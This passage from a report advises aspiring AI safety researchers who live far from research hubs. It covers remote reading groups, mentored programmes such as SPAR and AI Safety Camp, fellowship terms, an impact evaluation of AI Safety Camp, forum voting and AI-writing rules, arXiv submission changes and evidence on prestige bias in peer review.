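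But recordings are a poor substitute for a convenient meeting time. In an informal survey by Bottanelli and colleagues, more than 80% of respondents preferred to attend live. The AISafety.com group meets at 20:45 Central European Time, which in winter is late morning in San Francisco but 1:15 a.m. in Mumbai. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars usually start at 13:00 Eastern Time, or 3 a.m. in Melbourne in May. Bottanelli and colleagues consider 15:00 to 17:00 GMT the best single compromise, but that is the middle of the night in eastern Australia.

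A group with members on several continents could alternate between 08:00 and 17:00 UTC. The earlier time suits Asia, Australia and Europe, and the later one suits Europe, Africa and the Americas. *Strength is in engagement*, an account of another online seminar series, reports that moving one session to suit Europe and Asia raised attendance from both. But people forget irregular meetings, and members in Melbourne and New York may never meet. If each half is large enough, two groups with fixed times and shared notes would probably work better.

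A reading group can write something together with little extra work if it already has notes. At Data Ethics Club, members type their main points into a shared document during the discussion. An organiser then turns these into a short article on the themes, disagreements and open questions, and the group sometimes sends it to the people whose work it discussed. The club had published 22 of these articles by 2022 and had sent comments to the UK Statistics Authority. An AI safety group could post the same kind of article on LessWrong. A reading list can also be useful to others. For example, LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page reuses the references that Murfet's seminar collected.

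### Why groups lapse

Almost all the evidence on why AI safety groups last or close comes from their organisers, who sometimes wrote their accounts to raise money. Nobody seems to have compared groups that survived with groups that didn't. The nearest systematic research is on hospital journal clubs, where trainee doctors discuss papers. *Model for implementation of a modern journal club in medical physics residency programs* cites a study that counted a club as successful if it lasted two years and at least half the trainees came. Success was most closely associated with compulsory attendance, free food and small training programmes. Online volunteer groups can't make attendance compulsory or serve free food, which may be partly why they are so fragile.

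Attendance is usually the first thing to decline in a reading group. The University of British Columbia's AI safety club started a fortnightly paper group in September 2025, and its event pages show 15 people at the first session, 5 at the third and 7 at the fifth. This group met in person, so distance can't explain the drop. Event pages may also overstate turnout. The page for the Guaranteed Safe AI seminar in May 2026, *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI*, lists 54 attendees, more than twice the live audience its organisers report, so the number probably includes people who registered but didn't come. Organisers can measure participation better by counting how many people speak and how many return the following month.

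A session that has turned into a lecture is another warning sign. In *Professional experiences with journal club implementation in postgraduate nursing*, a 2025 interview study, participants lost interest when they only had to listen. Meeting less often may also help. *Implementing a successful journal club in an anesthesiology residency program* reports that monthly meetings work best because interest can fade with more frequent ones. The mechanism design group switched to monthly meetings after finishing its twelve-week list. But the evals group has lasted with weekly meetings, so organisers should probably meet less often only when attendance or the supply of presenters falls.

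Discussion can also go on for years without producing anything that outsiders can use. After the 2025 edition of AI Safety Camp's unconference, a commenter on *MAISU Minimal AI Safety Unconference* asked where to find the recordings and other outputs. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review*, Lummis (2024) planned a debate between supporters and critics that would lead to a written dialogue. The 2025 review lists six talks and no debate, and the goals for 2026 again include a debate with a write-up. When a group plans the same write-up two years in a row, the organisers should either name someone to write it or choose something smaller, such as a page of notes after each meeting.

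The most common weakness is dependence on one person. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars stopped for two months in 2024 because the main organiser had an accident. Small delays can show that an organiser is overstretched. A reader asked for the call link under the announcement for the seminar *Samuel Teuber*, and the organiser saw the question only after the talk.

Bottanelli and colleagues advise organisers not to work alone, since someone will eventually have to cover for them. The evals group has a host and a co-host. The Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars keep a list of future speakers. On their funding page, they sought $10,000 to guarantee a year of monthly sessions, or $30,000 to add a second organiser, social events and the debate. Without funding, they would have continued only sporadically. Horizon Omega secured funding for 2026, and the series was still running that May. A small discussion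 group needs far less, because its members can take turns hosting and share the passwords and mailing list.

Even two organisers may not be enough if both move on. The metauni reading group had two and still closed after 20 months. Farrugia-Roberts has since moved to Oxford and started a new AI safety reading group with students there.

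## Getting supervised research experience remotely

Members of a reading group learn to find weak points in other people's research, but they may never have chosen a research question, run an experiment or written up a result themselves. People usually learn these skills from a supervisor. Those without one nearby can apply to a remote mentored programme, where participants work online on a project under a more experienced researcher, usually for about three months.

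The main programmes work in much the same way. Researchers propose projects, the organisers publish a list, and applicants pick the ones that interest them. The person leading each project usually decides who joins. The team meets weekly by video, and its members divide up the work to be done between meetings. At the end the team presents its results, and some teams continue until they have a paper.

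A round of SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) takes about half a year, from mentor applications to the end of the research. For the spring 2026 round, mentors applied in November 2025, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. Participants could apply from 17 December to 14 January, and teams worked from 16 February to 16 May. The day before the deadline, SPAR warned that it would probably not run another round until the autumn, so anyone who missed the deadline was likely to wait more than half a year.

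### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp lets people lead projects quite early in their careers, since anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply. The organisers help successful applicants turn their ideas into plans, and each lead then reviews applications from prospective participants and picks a team. A participant's supervisor may therefore be only a little more experienced than the participant.

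AI Safety Camp teams usually have three to five people. In the 2024 edition, each team had a research lead, who directed the work, and a team coordinator. Members had to work at least five hours a week, including a weekly meeting. The minimum had been ten hours the year before, and individual projects can require more. The teams presented their results over four days in April.

The camp's 11th edition ran from January to April 2026. The organisers planned for more than 150 people and 40 projects, including both technical research and campaigns to pause AI development. Team applications for the next edition were open from 13 to 29 November 2026, according to cleverhack. The camp has no single admissions standard because each lead looks for something different.

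Whether participants get paid depends on how much money the organisers raise. For the 11th edition, they proposed stipends of $1,000 for each team member and $1,500 for each lead, but only for people who said it would help their work. The fundraising page for the 12th edition doesn't mention stipends. The first $126,000 was for running costs, including organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing power. Applicants should assume they won't be paid.

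### SPAR

SPAR is larger and expects more of its mentors. It looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow. Mentors supervise for 2 to 10 hours a week. Participants work for 5 to 20 hours a week, depending on the project. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects in AI safety, policy, security and, for the first time, biosecurity. Its mentors came from organisations such as Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and RAND, an American policy research institute. The previous round, in autumn 2025, had 80 projects and 309 participants in 55 countries, according to Kairos, which runs SPAR.

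Participants can apply to several projects at once, and mentors judge each application separately. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. SPAR's *Advice for applying* uses these figures to encourage people to apply widely, but each extra application may help less than they suggest. If the outcomes were independent, people who applied to one or two projects had roughly a 9% chance with each, and those who applied to six to ten had roughly a 5% chance. Perhaps people who applied to more projects chose some that didn't suit them or wrote hastier answers.

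Competition also varies between projects, which each drew between five and 249 applications in that round. SPAR now marks projects with few applicants, although these places can fill quickly once people see the label.

Applying to SPAR takes little time compared with the project itself. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reported spending eight hours on the autumn 2025 application and one hour on interviews before getting an offer. SPAR didn't ask for references, and it didn't pay participants. It doesn't require research experience, and many participants have had none. But yeedrag had already published a first-author conference paper and done a summer internship testing AI systems for weaknesses, so a beginner may be competing with applicants who have much more experience.

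### The Future Impact Group and Apart Research

The Future Impact Group (FIG) is a better fit for philosophers and policy researchers. Its projects cover AI governance, technical safety and the possible sentience of digital minds. *Our Vision for FIG* says that most jobs on the problems the group cares about are full-time and in a handful of cities, and that FIG wants to let talented people work on those problems part-time from elsewhere.

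Future Impact Group (FIG) runs a 12-week fellowship in which fellows join an existing project as research associates. *Our Fellowship* listed a commitment of 5 to 10 hours a week, and the advertisement for the *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, which closed in October 2025, listed at least eight. FIG also organises online coworking, helps when a project gets stuck and gives careers advice. Applicants may want to ask whether a particular project pays.

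In early 2026, the *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio* offered part-time remote work with the computer scientist and senior staff at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. One of its three projects was on insurance and liability for AI. Few people outside a hub could otherwise expect to write a paper with Bengio, so competition was probably much stronger than for an ordinary FIG project.

A person with no references or research record may do better to start with Apart Research, which runs weekend research hackathons, called sprints, that anyone can enter. A team chooses a problem within the sprint's theme, works on it for two or three days and submits a short report. Apart can then select people for its longer fellowship based on their work rather than their CVs. Its Swarm Alignment Hackathon took place on 6–8 November 2026.

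According to its *About* page, Apart Research had run more than 50 sprints by late 2026, with over 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects. More than 100 people had joined its fellowship. That is about one fellow for every 87 sprint participants, but many participants only want an interesting weekend, so the ratio isn't an acceptance rate. Apart doesn't list the fellowship's hours, pay or acceptance rate alongside these totals, so applicants have to ask.

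The acceptance rates for FIG and AI Safety Camp are also hard to determine. A May 2026 LessWrong guide, which cleverhack summarises, estimated rates of about 20% for part-time remote programmes and 3 to 10% for the selective full-time ones. SPAR's figures fit this estimate reasonably well.

### Full-time fellowships and where they allow people to work

Full-time fellowships pay much better, but most require fellows to live in or near a hub. An exception is the policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In summer 2026 it began with two weeks in Washington, after which fellows could work there or remotely, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship*. The table gives the terms IAPS advertised and those of four technical programmes in cleverhack's directory.

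| Programme | Where fellows work | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship | Remotely or in Washington, after two weeks in Washington | 3 months | $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows |
| MATS fellowship | Berkeley or London | 12 weeks | $1,250 a week, plus help with housing |
| MATS Residency | At a MATS office for at least a third of the time | 6–24 months | $155,000–285,000 a year |
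| LASR Labs | London | 13 weeks | £15,000 |
| Astra Fellowship | Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |

After the main MATS fellowship, more than 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS advertised extensions with $7,680 a month, continued mentoring and a budget for computing power. Funding and mentoring don't guarantee permission to work from anywhere, so a fellow who wants to go home for the extension should agree on the location with MATS and the mentor before making plans.

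The Anthropic Fellows Program is even more selective, accepting about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. In 2026 it lasted four months. A summary of the terms lists the weekly stipend as 3,850 US dollars, 2,310 pounds or 4,300 Canadian dollars, which suggests that the programme is set up for people in the United States, Britain and Canada. An applicant in Nairobi or São Paulo should check before applying whether they can take part from home and, if not, what visa they would need.

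Fellowships that require fellows to attend in person generally justify this by the people they will meet. Fellows on GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* spend three months in London doing a research project, attending seminars and getting to know researchers and policy professionals. MATS places fellows in Berkeley or London, depending on their mentor's preference, and gives them an office, a research manager and regular workshops. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge is also in person. Fellows who watch a seminar from home are less likely to hear afterwards which of the speaker's ideas failed, or that the speaker is about to hire someone.

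In-person programmes also pay more, take up more hours and select more strictly than remote ones. Any of these differences could make their graduates more successful, so fellows' careers can't prove that meeting in person helps, though organisers may be right that it does. The MATS Residency lets researchers who already have their own agenda spend up to two-thirds of their time away from its offices. MATS apparently thinks that experienced people need less time in the office than beginners do.

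### Arb Research's evaluation of AI Safety Camp

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, by Holton and Yagudin, is the most detailed study of what a remote mentored programme achieves. AI Safety Camp commissioned the study, and Arb Research, a small research firm, published it in January 2024. Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers who would not have without the camp.

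Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from every camp and got replies from 24 of the 249 people who had taken part. To avoid relying only on people who chose to reply, they also looked up the publications of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which ran online.

Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that grew directly out of it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

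The survey gave a higher figure. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) believed the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. But people who owe their career to a programme are more likely to answer its survey. If the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the true share would be four out of 249, or 1.6%. The report's final estimate was 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

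A much larger share of alumni were active in the field, with 17 of the survey respondents (71%) working in AI safety or on a side project in it. The gap between 71% and 7.9% makes it important to be clear about what the camp is credited with, because most of these people were interested in AI safety before they applied, and some were already moving into it.

To estimate the cost, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000. The camp would spend $6,000 for each new researcher with the smaller budget and a 10% rate, and $60,000 with the larger budget and a 5% rate. The report's headline range, $12,000 to $30,000, comes from the other two combinations. For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety, paid about $53,000 a year for each person it was helping to build their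 skills.

All these estimates are based on very few people. With eight successes out of 101, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15%. If the pessimistic 1.6% figure were correct, each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500, and the camp would no longer look like such clearly good value.

The calculation also leaves out the participants' time. One hundred people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks put in 12,000 hours. At the report's conversion rates, that is 1,200 to 2,400 hours for each new researcher, or about 7 to 14 months of full-time work. The other participants also learn something and may produce useful research, but the camp is cheap for donors partly because volunteers contribute so much unpaid time.

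### The dispute over the estimate

Arb Research was not a disinterested evaluator, because its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp. They and the camp's organisers could also comment on a draft. The report discloses all this and describes Sam Holton's investigation as independent, but Leech was one of the few survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the report presents him as a typical researcher produced by it. With only 24 replies, one such respondent makes a noticeable difference. The publication search is less open to this problem, although someone still had to judge which of the 21 people would have entered the field anyway.

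Readers also disputed whether counting researchers is a good measure. A few excellent researchers may contribute more than dozens of average ones, in which case a programme's value depends mostly on its best alumni. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one defender of the camp agreed that the measure was "not great" and that an independently commissioned report would have been better evidence, but asked who would have commissioned one. The same person didn't think the number of papers was a good measure either, for the camp or for research organisations in general.

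Later fundraising figures support the point about averages. AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects from its first nine editions that later received grants, totalling about $1.4 million. Two of the projects received about 65% of the money. One developed policy proposals for high-risk AI, and the other argued that artificial general intelligence can't be made safe. Grants are a poor measure of research quality, but they show how much a programme's results can depend on one or two teams.

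Holton and Yagudin had compared paying for a new researcher with paying for a "marginal" project, meaning one only just good enough to get a grant. Another reader pointed out that a new researcher might be far better than that, and Holton agreed that the wording was ambiguous. In a separate exchange, Holton estimated that the camp would yield 333 years of research per million dollars if each new researcher cost $30,000 and went on to do the equivalent of ten good years. The Center for AI Safety made a similar estimate for its own student course, but Holton had simply assumed the ten years, so the similarity is weak evidence for either estimate.

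The evaluation does give strong evidence that online programmes change some people's careers. Holton had expected almost every participant to be heading for AI safety already, and was surprised to find clear exceptions. Some of the alumni the report singled out, whom the camp had helped to start online, were by then working for organisations in a hub, including Fabien Roger at Redwood Research in Berkeley and Lucius Bushnaq at Apollo Research in London. Others weren't, including Alex Mallen at EleutherAI, which has no hub office, and Leech, who was doing a doctorate in Bristol.

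The other programmes haven't published anything comparable. SPAR reports that most of its projects lead to a published paper or a preprint, and that participants have published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML and found jobs in AI safety. Apart counts more than 60 publications, but its staff also do research, so this total doesn't show how many publications there were per fellow. The Future Impact Group says that its alumni have had offers from employers such as OpenAI and GovAI. Like BlueDot's figures, these results don't show how many participants would have done equally well without the programme. SPAR could investigate this by comparing applicants whom mentors narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, since it says that mentors often have more strong applicants than places.

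### Choosing a project and a mentor

The first step is to work out how many hours are reliably free each week, even during exams or busy periods at work. A person with five hours who spends one in a meeting and another reading messages has three left for research. That is enough to review literature or label data, but probably not to train models and fix the code when it breaks.

The next step is to pick several projects that need a skill the applicant already has. SPAR suggests searching its project list for terms such as "PyTorch" (a tool for building neural networks) or "law", and says that a good fit with the project matters more than a famous mentor. Applicants should also include a few projects with little competition. Two or three careful applications to unpopular projects may be worth more than ten hurried ones to Google DeepMind projects.

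Applicants should then look into each mentor. Recent papers show whether the mentor still works on the subject, and a former participant can say whether the mentor came to meetings and whether the team finished. The mentor's hours also matter. SPAR had just under four participants per project in autumn 2025, so a mentor who gave the minimum of two hours a week had about half an hour for each person. That may be enough for an experienced engineer, but a beginner who gets stuck could lose most of a week waiting for help.

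Applicants can use the interview to ask how the project will run and end. A good mentor should be able to describe the first two weeks of work, the smallest result worth writing up and what the team will do if the first experiment fails. The team should also agree early on who will write the paper and how to decide the order of authors, because many teams only start writing after the programme is over, when nobody has to attend meetings any more.

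One project at the 11th AI Safety Camp shows what to look for. Its lead wanted to start a YouTube channel of short AI safety videos. Each member would write at least one script and didn't have to commit to any work after the camp ended. If one member had left, the others could still have finished their scripts. The lead also hoped to reach 1,000 subscribers, a riskier goal because it depended on viewers as well as the team.

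Projects often fail because everyone's work depends on one person. If that person has to build a dataset before anyone else can start, for example, the whole team stops when they get busy. Other warning signs are a question that would take a doctoral student three years, a plan that relies on a model or dataset nobody has arranged access to, a lead who can't say how many hours they will give each week, and a large team in which nobody is responsible for tracking the work. If a team has no results halfway through, it should probably drop part of the plan and write up a smaller question.

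Some projects are worth trying even if they may not be finished. The founder of the AI Standards Lab, which began as a camp project and works on European AI standards, told donors to the camp's 11th edition that volunteers are well placed to start unusual projects, even though some will fail. Participants with other research to show can take that risk, but a safer project is better for someone who needs a first finished piece of work for their next application.

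### Unpaid part-time work and the people it excludes

Part-time volunteers have more reasons to leave a project than paid full-time fellows. When a deadline at work or a sick child takes up the week, people usually drop the commitment that pays nothing. They lose little by quitting, because they have no salary or visa at stake and may never have met the rest of the team. Those who stay must then take on the missing person's work, which makes them more likely to leave too. Nobody has compared dropout in paid and unpaid AI safety programmes while controlling for how selective the programmes are, so the size of the effect is unknown.

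Part-time research progresses slowly. Over three months, five hours a week comes to about 65 hours, and 20 hours a week comes to about 260. A full-time fellow working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks puts in 480. A part-time participant can go a month without seeing a result, and must spend part of each session remembering where they left off.

Unpaid programmes also favour people with money and free time. A software engineer with a good salary and free evenings can easily take part, and so can a student whose parents pay the rent. It is much harder for someone with a second job, small children or a long shift that changes every week. SPAR's 55 countries show that it reaches people far from the hubs, but not whether it reaches people without money in any of them.

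Full-time fellowships also exclude some people who support a family and may not be able to give up a permanent job for 12 weeks in Berkeley, however good the stipend. Working ten unpaid hours a week can be more realistic for them. One AI Safety Camp participant described using the programme to move from a career in the US government into AI safety.

A small stipend would help some of the people who can't afford to join unpaid programmes. AI Safety Camp proposed $1,000 for each team member, which comes to less than $8 an hour for ten hours a week over three months. That is far below the minimum wage in London, but in Lagos or Delhi it might replace the income from a second job. However, the money has to be certain before people apply. In 2023, AI Safety Camp couldn't promise team members anything because a confirmed grant had fallen through, and someone who needs the income can't turn down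 other work in the hope of a replacement grant.

Some part-time programmes pay. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, offers a $5,000 stipend for its *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The fellowship is hybrid, so participants may have to travel. People who need both a wage and a fully remote place have few options and may have to look for a grant.

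## Publishing and getting noticed from outside a hub

A finished project helps its author's career only if the right people read it. In Berkeley, a researcher can mention a result over lunch, and someone may open the paper that afternoon. A remote researcher depends much more on strangers finding the work online.

### Who can post on the forums and how posts spread

Researchers publish much of the field's informal work on three connected sites: LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has more about policy, funding and careers. Anyone can read all three sites and open an account on LessWrong or the EA Forum under a real name or a pseudonym. LessWrong's moderators check the first post or comment from each new account before it goes live, according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. After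 that, most users can post without review.

Readers then vote, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Karma is roughly the total of the votes a user's posts and comments have received. According to a LessWrong page by jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from someone with 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth one point from a new user, six from someone with 1,000 karma, nine from someone with 10,000 and at most 16. The EA Forum's page on vote strength gives the same scale.

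Users disagree about whether weighted voting is fair. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, an EA Forum debate, one user thought the gap in voting power between new and established users was too wide, because a couple of heavy downvotes can quickly bury a reasonable comment. Another thought weighted votes helped keep moderation sustainable, and usually agreed with the result when a post's score fell below zero. New authors depend on early approval from long-standing users, and remote authors are less likely to know any of them.

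The front pages of LessWrong and the EA Forum favour recent posts with high scores, so a post that gets few votes in its first day or two soon drops out of sight. According to the EA Forum's user guide, most posts there are eligible for the front page unless the author opts out or moderators categorise them as "personal blog" posts. Readers have to change a filter to see those posts. LessWrong has a similar division.

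The Alignment Forum is much more selective. In 2021, it had 50 to 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Even for people who work on alignment professionally, the administrators usually wait until several members are excited about their work before admitting them, partly because each new member also becomes a curator.

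In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying for membership twice in 2020 and never getting a reply. The student finally reached a moderator through a co-author who was a member and knew one. They published their post from the co-author's account, but the student couldn't answer comments on it.

The Alignment Forum has since made it easier for non-members to take part. They can submit a post directly, and the forum promises a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if it rejects the post. The post appears on LessWrong in the meantime. If the forum accepts it, the author can also join the discussion of it on the Alignment Forum. Remote authors can therefore reach the same readers as members, and have little reason to worry about membership early on.

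### Rules on text written with AI

Many remote researchers write in a second language, so the forums' rules on AI-written text affect them more than most. LessWrong allows authors to use AI for research, code and light editing. But if a model wrote or substantially rewrote a passage, the author must put it in a labelled block, even if a person edited it afterwards. LessWrong also runs an automatic detector and rejects posts that score above a threshold. It is unlikely to approve a new user's post if most of the text is labelled as AI-written.

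LessWrong's moderators want readers to be able to trust that an author believes what a post says and can explain why. Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that he dictates rough drafts, has a model tidy them and then edits the result. The moderators replied that this was fine, and that their AI detector wouldn't have flagged any of the four posts he mentioned. One moderator also said that authors who had used AI heavily but stood behind every word could ask before publishing. Newcomers in that position should ask, because moderators don't know them and get many poor AI-written posts every day.

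The EA Forum is more permissive. According to its policy on AI-written text, it has scanned posts with a detector called Pangram since July 2026 and labels those it finds to be partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Authors can check the label by saving a draft, and can dispute it with the moderators. Moderators may move a bad AI-written post to the personal blog category. The policy recommends using AI to correct a non-native speaker's grammar. On either site, the safest approach is to write the draft oneself and ask a model to point out mistakes, because a few clumsy sentences probably put off fewer readers than an AI label does.

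### From a first comment to a citation

A comment is usually a better first contribution than a post. It takes an hour instead of a month, and whoever wrote the post will probably read it. The Alignment Forum welcomes any thought that someone would raise with a colleague in their lab, and people without a lab can use the same standard. For example, a commenter might ask why an experiment lacks a control, or show that a graph doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it.

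The commenter can then run the missing control and publish the result as a post. By then a few people may recognise their name, and some of them may have strong votes or be able to promote the post to the Alignment Forum. The administrators watch both sites for people whose contributions are regularly good enough to promote.

Citations normally come later than votes and for different reasons. Readers may vote for a post because they enjoyed it or agreed with it, but researchers cite work they need, such as a dataset, a method, a counterexample or a number to compare with their own. A dull post with a useful measurement may therefore get more citations than an opinion piece with 200 points. Authors can make a post easier to cite by giving it a descriptive title, stating the main result near the top and linking to the code.

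### Forum posts, preprints and conference papers

An author can also post a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) or submit to a conference. Most machine-learning preprints appear on arXiv, a free server with volunteer moderators.

| | Forum post | Preprint on arXiv | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before others can read it | Usually none, except for new accounts | Usually days, sometimes weeks | Usually months |
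| Main readers | People already interested in AI safety | Machine-learning researchers | Machine-learning researchers, including many who don't follow AI safety |
| Who checks it | Mostly readers, after publication | Moderators, for relevance and basic quality | Expert reviewers |
| Credit | Reputation within AI safety | Academic citations | Citations and a recognised publication |
| Main obstacle for an unknown author | Getting early votes | Finding someone to endorse them | Passing review and paying to attend |

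The Alignment Forum's founders thought a good forum could serve the field better than journals or conferences, because it publishes immediately and lets many readers judge quality. Their argument is convincing for early ideas, which can become outdated during months of review. But university committees give forum posts little weight when they select doctoral students or hire.

Authors can post a preprint, submit the same paper to a conference that allows preprints, and write a forum summary of a few hundred words that links to the paper. The summary reaches AI safety researchers who might not notice the paper among thousands of others, and academics can cite the paper.

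### Getting onto arXiv without an institution

arXiv requires most people to get an endorsement from an established author before they first submit to a subject area. The endorser doesn't review the paper in detail, but is expected to know the applicant or look at the paper and check that it belongs in that field. Until January 2026, people with an email address from a recognised university or research institution could generally skip this step. The new rule requires first-time authors to get a personal endorsement even if they have such an address. The chair of arXiv's editorial council said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

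Authors with no institution already needed an endorsement, so the formal requirement barely changed for them, but they now compete with new university authors for endorsers' time. A remote researcher may have to ask a stranger, while a student at a large university can ask a supervisor. Some endorsers refuse all requests from strangers. Monperrus, a computer scientist who receives many such requests, has a three-step procedure that starts with asking for a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity.

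An institutional email address still helps in some fields. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv may automatically endorse mathematicians who have one and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted. Without an institutional address, a mathematician with a co-authored paper has to find an endorser for their own first submission. Once someone has posted in a section, they don't need another endorsement for later papers there.

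arXiv made three other changes between late 2025 and October 2026, which Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, describes as part of a long battle with AI-written spam. In late 2025, its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. This is inconvenient for remote researchers, because someone without much computing power can write a literature review or a policy argument more easily than run a large experiment. Such authors can publish on a forum or use another repository. Stanford Libraries offers Stanford authors a permanent identifier for papers affected by the change, and Zenodo, a public repository, gives one to anybody for free.

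In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers. An author working alone has nobody else to catch such mistakes, so they should open every reference before submitting.

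arXiv's latest change, from 1 October 2026, limits everyone to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time volunteer moderators have, and points out that rejected submissions count towards it. Few remote researchers write more than two papers a month, so the cap should rarely affect them directly, and it might even help by reducing delays. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers, which can delay other authors' papers for days or weeks.

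arXiv's author cap did not immediately reduce total submissions, which reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 1,360 a day, so posting a paper on arXiv does very little by itself to get it read.

### Whether names and affiliations influence readers

Readers have many papers to choose from, and the quickest way to decide which to open is to look for a familiar name or institution. The best experiments on this come from academic peer review.

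In 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin published a study of reviewing at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had about 500 submissions. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review), and two couldn't (double-blind review). The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were 1.63 times as high for single-blind reviewers as for double-blind reviewers. The ratio was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 25% chance of a favourable recommendation from a double-blind reviewer, these ratios imply that its chance with a single-blind reviewer would be about 35% if it came from a top university and 41% if it came from a top company.

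The comparison is strong because both groups judged the same papers, but it covers only one conference. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design and statistical methods. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (Seeber and Bacchelli, 2017) compared computer science conferences and found that those with single-blind review published a smaller share of papers by newcomers. This supports the experiment's result but doesn't prove that visible names caused the gap, because the conferences may have differed in other ways.

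In a 2022 experiment on fame, Jürgen Huber and colleagues invited about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, Smith's much less known former doctoral student. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% of those invited agreed to review when they saw Smith's name, 30.7% when they saw no name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's.

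Huber's team then randomly gave one of three versions of the paper to the reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name, so that Smith's admirers couldn't distort the result by volunteering in larger numbers. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, so the difference came from fame, not affiliation. But few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate, and one economics paper can't show how large the effect usually is.

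Experiments on location have found smaller effects. In one study covered by *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, readers rated the same research summaries twice, once with a source from a high-income country and once with one from a low-income country. The high-income source raised the score for strength of evidence by only 1.35 points out of 100, which could have been chance, and the score for relevance by 4.5 points. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes a larger experiment, in which more than 4,000 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts that differed in the author's country and university. It found little bias of either kind.

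Other evidence is less reassuring. *The present and future of peer review* cites a study in which single-blind review of medical conference abstracts favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries. Reviewers who are unsure may also rely more on reputation when deciding which papers a conference should accept than when rating an abstract for a survey. Controlled experiments on real papers are difficult to run, so most cover only one journal or conference, and *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that their conclusions can be incompatible.

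Taken together, these studies suggest that a remote author's main disadvantage is being unknown. Having an address in Nairobi or Warsaw probably matters less.

### What carries over to the forums

None of these experiments took place on an AI safety forum. A peer reviewer has agreed to read the whole paper, but a forum reader can leave after one paragraph or never click on the title. The first part of the Huber experiment is therefore the closest parallel, because it measured whether people would spend time on a paper at all. Smith's name raised the share of people willing to do so by about a quarter compared with no name. The effect could be larger on a forum, where readers choose among dozens of posts in a few seconds.

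Pseudonyms remove some of the bias. Readers can't favour a Stanford author if they don't know where the author works, and someone with no degree can build a reputation under an invented name. But readers can still favour established users, because the same name appears on everything a user posts, and a pseudonymous account with 20,000 karma is famous on LessWrong much as Smith is in economics.

Forum readers can also see a post's score, which may amplify small early differences. In a 2013 experiment on a news discussion site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments one artificial upvote, and those comments' final ratings were about 25% higher on average. If the forums work similarly, friends who upvote an author's post in the first hour raise its final score by more than the number of votes they cast.

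### Whether good work finds its readers

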